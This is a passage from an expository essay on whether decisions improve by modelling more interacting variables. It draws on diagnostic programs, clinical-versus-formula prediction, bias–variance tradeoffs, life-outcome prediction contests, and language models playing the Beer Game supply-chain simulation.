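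Heckerman and Nathwani found the true disease unworkable as a standard, although it would seem a better one. In a separate study, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features completely hid the difference between the two versions of the program. For many pathologists, learning to recognise features correctly may therefore matter more than having a program that relates them correctly.

Pathfinder 1 already accounted for some dependencies because its developers had merged features that obviously depended on each other, as Heckerman explains in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). For instance, they combined the size and distribution of dead areas into a single feature with four values. The later test therefore measured only the benefit of representing the remaining dependencies, and might have shown a larger benefit without these merges.

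The same 1988 paper compares three ways of combining evidence, all of which assume some kind of independence and start from the same probabilities. In 24 cases, a method like MYCIN's led to diagnoses as good for patients as those from standard probability theory, although the specialist thought its probabilities less accurate. A cruder method, which Heckerman's group had devised before learning much about the subject, was worse by about 10,000 micromorts, equivalent to an extra 1% chance of death. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1991 losses, because the cases and the scale differed. But the comparison shows that a sounder method of reasoning can make a program much better without representing more dependencies.

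### Patients with several diseases

Pathfinder can assume that each sample contains one disease, but patients in general medicine often have several. Discovering one disease can then explain a symptom that would otherwise point to another. Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, studied this with QMR-DT, a program that covers 600 diseases, 4,000 findings and 40,000 links between them. They compared three models built from the same probabilities:

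- Simple Bayes assumes that the patient has exactly one disease and that findings are independent given that disease.
- Multimembership Bayes allows several diseases but calculates the probability of each one separately. It combines evidence in the same way as MYCIN.
- Noisy OR also allows several diseases, and gives each one its own chance of causing a finding. A finding is absent only if every disease that the patient has, and every other possible cause, fails to produce it.

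Suppose two diseases each affect 10% of patients, each causes fever 80% of the time, and nothing else causes it. A patient has a fever, so under noisy OR each disease has a probability of 53%. A test then proves she has the second disease. The probability of the first falls to 12%, because the second already explains her fever. Under multimembership Bayes it stays at 53%, and under simple Bayes it falls to zero even though she could have both.

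Heckerman and Shwe tested the models on 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*, comparing the results with the diagnoses pathologists established at autopsy. Noisy OR matched those diagnoses most closely overall. In a patient with four disorders, it gave five diseases a probability above one half. Of the 50 diseases that noisy OR ranked highest, multimembership Bayes gave 43 a probability above one half, and simple Bayes gave none.

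This is more direct evidence for the claim than the Pathfinder test, because all three models used the same probabilities and differed only in their assumptions. But the sample was small, and Heckerman and Shwe relied on graphs of the probabilities rather than a single measure of accuracy. Simple Bayes also came closer for some patients with only one disorder, because its main assumption was true of them.

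The improvement required far more computing. Heckerman and Shwe knew of no practical way to calculate the exact probabilities under noisy OR, so they estimated them using 70,000 to 100,000 random samples per case. This took up to three hours on a computer of the time, while the other models took less than a second.

Noisy OR is itself a drastic simplification. An average finding is linked to ten diseases, and a complete table of how those diseases jointly affect it would need 1,024 probabilities. Noisy OR needs only 11, one for each disease and one for all other causes.

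In three cases, noisy OR ranked the correct disease only 74th, 116th and 212th. Each of these patients had a single disorder, so mishandling a combination of diseases can't explain the errors. Heckerman and Shwe note that the true diagnosis isn't always the most probable one given the evidence. The stored probabilities may also have been wrong, and if so, a more elaborate network built from them would have repeated the error.

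### AI and physicians on difficult diagnoses

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have since overtaken the older diagnostic programs. The developers of a language model don't choose which medical dependencies it represents, so researchers can't easily do what Heckerman and Nathwani did and compare it with a version that lacks them.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's o1 series in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026). Newer models had replaced these by the time of publication. Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* are a traditional test for diagnostic programs, and the researchers gave o1-preview 143 of them. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. It did better than physicians on 101 cases for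 which the researchers had physicians' results. It was about as accurate on cases published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, so memorised answers probably don't explain its success.

They also tested o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians suggested diagnoses at three points, using the information available at each. Two other physicians judged the suggestions and could rarely tell which came from the model. The table shows how often the model and each physician gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

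| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was smallest at admission, when the most information was available. If the lead came from relating many findings to one another, one might expect it to grow as findings accumulated. But patients may be easier for everyone to diagnose by then, which would leave less room for improvement.

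A study of Google's medical model AMIE, described in NEJM Journal Watch, suggests a similar conclusion. On more than 300 of the journal's cases, AMIE outperformed unassisted physicians, even though they had test results and it had only the history of the illness. Its advantage can't have come from having more facts about the patient. It may have related the facts better, or it may just have had information on more diseases.

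Consistency probably helps too, as it did for MYCIN. Brodeur and colleagues found that 553 clinicians' estimates of disease probabilities in five primary-care cases varied much more widely than the models' estimates.

Models also succeed on cases that most doctors get wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* reports results on questions that combine a medical image with a description of the patient. On questions that fewer than 40% of physicians answered correctly, the model Claude 3.7 was right 86.5% of the time and physicians 33.4%. These figures exaggerate the model's overall lead, because choosing questions that physicians found hard guarantees them a low score, but they do show that the model and the physicians tended to fail on different cases.

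In October 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published its first AI-generated diagnosis, from a system called Dr. CaBot, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI system detailed diagnostic reasoning makes its case*.

HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that models were highly accurate at final diagnoses but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider. This need not conflict with the results from Boston, because a list can contain the right diagnosis and still leave out others that would be dangerous to miss. In another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at including such "cannot-miss" diagnoses.

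These studies leave little doubt that machines can outperform doctors at diagnosing difficult cases from written information. They are much weaker evidence that machines do so by tracking more interrelated variables, because the models differ from doctors in many other ways, such as how much medicine they have learned. The older and smaller experiments on Pathfinder and QMR-DT are better evidence for this, because they come closer to changing only the dependencies among the variables.

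### Whether narrow skills combine

Even if a program diagnoses better than any doctor, we might learn little from it about decisions in general. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted around 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, accepts that expert systems outperform people within narrow fields. It denies that this shows anyone can combine them effectively into a single capable agent.

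The critic argued that a program with only one skill can perform it as efficiently as possible, but that an agent with many other skills would perform it much less efficiently. Human brains may be general partly because they are noisy and patched together, which may also be why people rarely do any one task perfectly. The critic therefore expected progress to come from gradual improvements to expert systems, and asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone.

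This was a reasonable objection to expert systems like MYCIN. Adding Pathfinder to MYCIN would have produced a program with two separate skills. A certainty factor of 0.6 in MYCIN describes a change in belief, while a probability of 0.6 in Pathfinder describes a level of belief. Neither program would have accounted for how a patient's cancer treatment affects which antibiotics she can safely take. Such interactions between fields are the ones a mind with a larger network of factors should handle best.

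The critic's expectations about how AI would develop turned out to be wrong. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules in 2017. More importantly, developers built general-purpose models by training single models on material from many fields, not by joining expert systems together. The models acquired many skills from this training. One commenter on the post had already asked why the limits of expert systems mattered if nobody was proposing to combine them.

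Generality has also been less of a handicap than the critic feared, at least in diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues note that language models consistently outperform the older diagnostic programs on the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, and do well on professional examinations, mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's o1, which was not built specifically for medicine, outperformed two experienced physicians at diagnosing emergency patients.

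The critic is still right that doing well at several separate tasks doesn't prove that a system can use its skills together. In the emergency test, for example, o1 only had to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately.

Their five cases on managing patients' care come closer to a test of combined skills, because each includes a series of questions about what to do next. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians who could also consult GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. A model that can both diagnose an illness and plan the patient's care already combines skills the critic expected to remain separate, although five written cases can't show how well it would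 combine them over weeks of treating a real patient.

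## When simple formulas match complex models

Long before language models outperformed doctors at diagnosis, short formulas matched or outperformed trained clinicians at other kinds of prediction. Many of these formulas add up a few variables and include no interactions between them. Their success is the strongest evidence against the claim that tracking more interrelated variables leads to better decisions.

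### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* brought this comparison to wide attention. Grove and Meehl define the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person considers the information on a case informally, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In mechanical prediction, someone applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to the information. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

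*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Mechanical procedures can be complicated, so these figures don't show that simple formulas are enough.

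The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) examined how crude a formula can be and still beat human judges in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear formula multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes put all the variables on a common scale and compared regression with three cruder methods: finding the weights that best reproduced a judge's own predictions, drawing weights at random but giving each the correct sign, and making all the weights equal. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened.

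| Task | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

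The judges came last on every task. Considering only the best judges hardly changes this result. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who judged neurosis and psychosis, only five beat equal weights, and none beat regression.

The formula imitating the judge contains only the judge's own opinions. Dawes argues that it succeeds because it applies the judge's policy the same way every time, while irrelevant details or the previous file can affect a person's judgment. Random weights did about as well as the imitation or better in these four comparisons, so the judges' exact weights added little beyond knowing whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction.

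These results are good evidence that consistency helps. They give little support for modelling interactions, because the winning formulas include none. The judges could consider interactions, but any gain from doing so was smaller than their losses elsewhere. A consistent procedure that included the right interactions might have done even better than the formulas, but Dawes's table doesn't include one.

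### Why adding works even when variables interact

In another experiment Dawes describes, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters set each ellipse's true value at *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* are its values on the three dimensions. Every term is a product, so the effect of each dimension depends on the other two. Yet an equally weighted sum of the dimensions correlated 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates.

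Suppose each dimension takes the values 1 to 6 equally often. Raising *i* by 1 raises the total by *j* + *k*, which ranges from 2 to 12. This effect varies a lot in size but is always positive, and a plain sum of *i*, *j* and *k* has a correlation of 0.97 with the total. If the values ran from −2.5 to 2.5 instead, raising *i* would often lower the total, and the correlation would be zero.

According to Dawes, linear formulas work well when a higher value on each variable predicts a better outcome whatever the values of the others. Students' test scores and past grades probably meet this condition. The farmer's choice of seed doesn't, because the new variety is better only with the new watering schedule.

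If she fits an additive formula to the same number of seasons of each of the four combinations, it predicts profits of 2.5 for changing nothing, 4.5 for either change alone and 6.5 for both. The predictions are poor (the true profits are 5, 2, 2 and 9), but they still lead her to the best combination. Then a watering ban forces her back to the old schedule. The formula still predicts a higher profit from the new seed, 4.5 against 2.5, so she plants it and earns 2, when the old seed would have earned her 5.

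Formulas also need someone who knows which variables to include. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features did. He concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it.

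### Bias, variance and noise

A model that includes interactions can describe the world more accurately and still predict worse, because it has more numbers to learn from the same data. If someone fits a model to many different samples of past cases, its expected squared error on a new case is

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average outcome. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if the true average were known.

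In the milder version of the farm, the four combinations earn 5, 6, 6 and 9 on average, and the interaction is only 2. Weather makes each season's profit vary around these averages with a variance of 16. The farmer could fit an additive formula, or she could allow for the interaction by averaging the seasons for each combination separately. With unlimited records, the additive formula would predict 4.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 8.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25. Separate averages have no bias, but their variance is a third higher because the farmer has to estimate four numbers instead of three from the same records.

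| Seasons of records for each combination | Additive formula (bias² + variance) | Separate averages (variance only) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 + 3.00 = 3.25 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 | 0.25 |

Noise adds 16 to every total. With fewer than 16 seasons per combination, the farmer predicts better by ignoring the interaction, even though it exists. In the original version of the farm, where the interaction is 10, the additive formula's squared bias is 6.25. Separate averages then predict better even with one season per combination. Before noise is added, their total is 16, compared with 18.25 for the additive formula.

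The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a model must estimate another number for each one it includes. Suppose the farmer has 20 on-off settings and 1,000 well-spread trials, with the same noise as before. Only three of the 190 pairs interact, each with an interaction of 2. Leaving out all the pairs adds 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 in squared bias. Including all 190 removes that bias but adds 190 × 16/1,000, or about 3, in variance. This is overfitting, in which a model treats accidents of the data as lasting relations and so predicts new cases worse. She would need about 4,000 trials before including every pair gave better predictions than leaving them all out. If she already knew which three pairs mattered, including only those would add less than 0.05 in variance.

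Dawes's results fit this pattern. He says that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per variable before its weights do better than equal ones. Regression did clearly better on the task with 861 patients and 11 test scores, which had 78 cases per variable. Equal weights did better on the grades task, which had 90 students and ten variables, or nine cases per variable.

### Ignoring information on purpose

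Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that less information, computation and time can make judgments more accurate. They study heuristics, simple rules that leave out much of what a person knows. A later chapter, *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012), rejects the usual view that such rules save effort but reduce accuracy.

*Robust priors for regularized regression* describes two of the best-known rules, using the example of choosing between a rural and an urban home. In tallying, each consideration gets one vote and the majority wins. In take-the-best, the chooser decides by the most predictive consideration on which the two homes differ and ignores the rest. Both rules require estimating few numbers or none, so their variance is low. When the world is noisy and past cases are few, this low variance can outweigh a large bias.

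Dawes gives an example with just one variable. Loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they judged 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave correct predictions for 80%, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. Dawes knew how the firms had fared when he chose that ratio, which overstates its accuracy, but the officers had the same ratio available.

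Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reply that it is never optimal to throw information away. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with beliefs about which relationships are likely, called a prior, and updates them as data come in. They prove that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior so strong that no amount of data could change it. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme, and models between the two performed better than either.

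On the mild version of the farm, with 16 seasons per combination, the additive formula and the separate averages both have an error of 1.00. If the farmer estimates the interaction and then halves it, her expected error falls to 0.875. To know that halving is about right, she needs some idea of how strong such interactions usually are.

 

Parpart and colleagues make the stronger case about accuracy, but they leave the time and effort of computing out of their proof. A fire commander with less than a minute to decide may still do best with a simple rule.

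### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of complex models on social outcomes took place in 2017. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. They gave research teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

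- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the household had faced
- whether the main caregiver had been laid off
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The 160 teams that made valid submissions saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers scored accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

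For comparison, an expert chose four variables for an ordinary regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this regression, and many were worse. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

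This result might mean that interactions among the variables matter little for these outcomes, or that there were too few families to learn those interactions from. The 12,942 variables form about 84 million pairs, but the teams had outcomes for roughly 2,100 families.

### What later studies changed

Six outcomes could have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. The model selected for each outcome improved on a regression using one automatically chosen variable by a median of 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was only 0.06.

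Height was an exception, with a gain of about 0.3. But when Cantrell and colleagues added one variable to the regression, the child's height percentile at age nine, the regression nearly matched the complex model. Like the teams in the Challenge, they had data on only about 2,100 families. They did not test newer methods such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables of data.

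*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest with far more data, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could train their models on government register data for about 4 million people. Others trained theirs on a survey with known outcomes for 987 people. The organisers scored models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model identifies more of the births that happen and predicts fewer that don't.

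The best register model scored 0.59, and a regression on a few demographic facts, such as age and number of children, scored 0.19. This is a much larger gain than in the American study. The winning method combined many decision trees, which can represent interactions, but it also used far more variables than the regression, so the gain can't be credited to interactions alone. The scoring may also exaggerate the gain, because the regression predicted a birth only if the probability was above 50%, while several teams adjusted their cut-off to raise their F1.

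In the survey data, a regression on a single variable, whether and when people intended to have a child, scored 0.64. Only 38% of the submitted models beat it, and the best scored 0.76. When Sivak and colleagues compared the best survey and register models on the same people, the survey model had smaller errors, although the register model was trained on about 4,000 times as many cases.

More cases helped, but the best register model gained little beyond about 100,000 people. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.50 when it was trained on a sample the size of the survey. A language model and another neural network designed for sequences of life events both scored 0.57, slightly below the decision trees.

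Medical prediction shows a similar pattern. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) cites a study of 227,087 heart-surgery patients in which the models were no more accurate than is usual for clinical records, and concludes that a large amount of data is not enough. Richer measurements may help more. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than...* (2025) used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958, a kind of information that surveys seldom include.

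The later studies have not overturned the Challenge's result for survey data on a few thousand families. They show that complex models can beat a simple baseline by a wide margin when there are many more cases, and that adding one well-chosen question can improve predictions more than adding millions of records.

### Choosing better experiments

Everyone in these contests had to work with data that others had collected, but someone who can run experiments can choose which data to collect. Suppose the farmer has her neighbours' records for 100 seasons, 94 with the old seed and old schedule and two with each of the other three combinations. With a noise variance of 16, her estimate of the interaction between seed and schedule has a variance of about 24. If she plants 100 trial plots instead, 25 for each combination, the variance falls to about 2.6. She would need more than 900 seasons of records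 like her neighbours' to get an estimate that precise.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models choose experiments better than human experts. Its eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, come from AI research. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

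Twenty-four experts who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. At least two attempted each task under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. More thinking between experiments also seemed to help, since an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became more efficient as it generated more text while planning.

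This is direct evidence that a more capable agent can get more out of each experiment, which makes scarce data less of an obstacle. The evidence about interactions is less direct, because Jaffe and Sherburn didn't measure how many variables a model considered together. The tasks also gave models a quick and reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

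The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A researcher who skips this check can start overfitting by building on a chance result.

### When each side is right

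Critics of tracking more variables are right about tasks like selecting students. Each variable shifts the prediction in the same direction whatever the values of the others, the outcomes are noisy, and there may be only a hundred past cases. Under these conditions, a more complex model would reduce bias only slightly and could add a lot of variance.

Supporters are right when an interaction can reverse the effect of a choice, as it does with the farmer's seed, and the decision-maker can learn about that interaction. Thousands of cases or a few well-chosen experiments may be enough to learn it, and prior knowledge can replace both. For example, representing dependencies helped in Pathfinder because a specialist supplied the probabilities, so the program didn't have to learn them from patients' records.

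Supporters can also point out that a capable decider can fall back on the simple formula, but only if it can tell when extra variables don't help. Cantrell and colleagues included the one-variable regression among the candidates for every outcome, yet for 31% of outcomes their procedure selected a model that did worse than that regression on new families. With so few cases, the data were too noisy to show reliably which model was best.

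## Decisions with delayed effects and several decision makers

Unlike predicting a student's grades, placing an order changes the situation that a manager and other people face, often several weeks later. Business teachers and researchers have studied such decisions since the 1960s with the Beer Game, a simulation from MIT, and researchers have recently had language models play it.

### The Beer Game

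A factory brews beer and ships it to a distributor, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer, who sells to customers. One player runs each of the four firms and decides each week how many cases to order from the next firm up or, at the factory, how many to brew. The beer usually takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog (ordered beer that the firm can't yet deliver) costs $1 a week. The team wants the lowest total cost for all four firms, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

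A small rise in customer demand can become a much larger rise in orders by the time it reaches the factory. In a simplified case with no delays, each firm wants to hold as much stock as its customer ordered in the latest week. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week and now buy 8. The retailer orders 8 to replace what it sells and 4 more to raise its stock, which makes 12. The wholesaler sees orders rise from 4 to 12, so it orders 12 plus another 8, or 20. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68.

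The following week customers buy 8 again. The retailer has enough stock and orders only 8, the wholesaler cuts its order to 4, and the distributor orders nothing. Supply-chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect.

When deliveries are delayed, a firm that forgets what it has already ordered will order too much. Suppose a firm is 12 cases short of its target stock and deliveries take three weeks. If it looks only at its stock, it orders 12 extra cases this week, 12 next week and 12 the week after, because nothing has arrived yet. The first delivery closes the gap, and the other 24 cases are surplus.

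Players do make this mistake. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a study that the journal *Management Science* published in 1989, analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. Customer demand rose from 4 cases to 8 in week 5 and then stayed there. These are the averages for the 11 games:

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
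| Largest weekly order, in cases | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

The teams' costs averaged $2,028. Sterman calculated that they could have spent $204 by following a simple formula that used only the information they had:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. Both should be 1. Sterman found the best settings by simulating this game, so players could not have known the right target in advance, but the difference is tenfold, so they could still have done much better.

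When he fitted the formula to each player's orders, the average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the goods on order. In the example above, a firm that counts one third of the goods on order would order 12 extra cases, then 8, then about 5, for a total of about 25 when it needs 12.

The players gave too little weight to one variable whose effect came late. The network was not too large for them, since the formula uses only a handful of quantities, about as many as people can hold in mind. Their error supports the case for a better model more than the case for considering more variables.

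Players didn't necessarily learn from the error either. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew demand climbing steeply and then collapsing. They blamed customers for swings that the players themselves had caused. A manager who blames customers will try to forecast demand better, but even with a perfect forecast, a manager who ignores goods already on order will still order too much.

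Sterman doubts that managers of real firms forget their own orders. He expects the error to arise in whole markets, such as commercial construction, where each developer knows its own unfinished buildings but not its rivals'.

### Language models in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in charge of each firm and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. The table shows average costs over 20 weeks.

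| Players | Total cost | Compared with human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 266% higher |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% higher |
| Human teams | $3,207 | |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | 35% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | 77% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B, best set-up | $652 | 80% lower |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, cut costs by 70%. Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than anything else they varied, and that firms should look for models that reason well.

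Size clearly wasn't decisive, because Qwen-3 4B, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), beat a model with 70 billion. But the smaller model is labelled Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the appendix, and that model is smaller still and doesn't specialise in long reasoning. If that label is correct, reasoning ability can't fully explain its success.

The human average is also a little misleading, because a few disastrous games pushed it up. Seven of the 11 student teams in the comparison spent less than GPT-5 mini did on average, and Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth team that spent $208,920. The small model's lead is more convincing, because its average cost in its best set-up was lower than the $696 spent by the best student team.

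That set-up added a coordinating program that told every firm what customers were buying that week, and a budget that limited how much each firm could order. Information about current demand helped every model that received it, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 18% and GPT-4o mini's by 38%. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied brought GPT-4o mini's total reduction to 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra material than with current demand alone.

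### Instability that grows along the chain

A model with low average costs can still occasionally do very badly. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times with the same customer demand. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can place different orders in the same situation.

With Qwen-3 4B, these differences between runs were barely visible at the retailer and much larger at the distributor and the factory. They also grew from week to week, because an odd early order left a firm with too much or too little stock later. They appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused them. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip.

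They use a simplified mathematical model to explain it. Each firm forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order and the rest to its previous forecast. It then orders enough to keep stock and goods on order, less any backlog, at θ times the forecast. Each step up the chain multiplies the variance of orders by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The factory is three steps above the retailer, so when random variation in the retailer's orders reaches the factory, its variance is at least 2.6³ (about 18) times as large. The multiplier is the same even when the original variation is small.

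A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for each order. Runs still differed substantially, and some orders were extreme. They conclude that the models have no stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on order. Taking the most frequent answer doesn't remove a mistake that most of the answers share.

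Two other remedies worked. One was a spending limit, set at twice total customer demand, which stopped a firm from placing huge orders in a panic. The other was further training, in which the model played many simulated games and became more likely to place the kinds of order that had led to lower costs. The results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks were:

| | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
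|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The limit made costs about as steady as training did, although it did not make the model better at choosing orders. But someone has to set the limit, and it will prevent little if it is too loose or stop firms from responding to real increases in demand if it is too tight.

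The successful training used one shared model that learned from all four positions in the chain. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's own costs, the chain performed worse than it had with no training.

### One stronger player

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* when they improved a single player. They gave one firm a strong reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) and the other three a weaker model from the same developer. In these games, each player tried to minimise its own firm's costs.

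When a stronger model replaced a weaker one as wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own costs but raised the supply chain's total cost above that of four weaker models. Only a stronger retailer, which sees customer demand directly, moderately reduced the total. Jiang and colleagues explain that a firm further up the chain sees only the distorted orders of the firm below it. The stronger model also failed to account for goods already on order, so it used its extra ability to react more sharply to those distorted orders.

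Costs were lowest when all four firms had the stronger model and could see each other's stock and backlogs. But Long and colleagues found that stock data helped little and often made the swings larger. The two experiments used different models and demand patterns, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a set of business tests for AI, isolates one player's skill by having the model under test run only the retailer while the other three firms follow fixed formulas. The game lasts 25 weeks, and customer demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in week 2. Yang and colleagues combined each model with several decision-making methods, and the table gives the total cost for five of them.

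| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 25,400 | 53,600 | 46,700 | 21,200 |
| Self-refinement | 46,700 | 47,300 | 46,400 | 46,700 |
| Discussion among several copies | 19,400 | 54,700 | 46,700 | 36,900 |
| Memory of earlier cases | 22,500 | 38,200 | 29,900 | 25,000 |
| Instructions improved by trial and error | 25,700 | 30,900 | 46,700 | 19,900 |

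In self-refinement, a model criticises its first answer and revises it. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, this raised DeepSeek-V3's costs by 84% and lowered GPT-4.1's by 12%. Among the newer models, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's costs and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Each result is a single figure, and costs can vary a great deal from run to run, so the 12% reduction may be luck, though the large increases are less likely to be.

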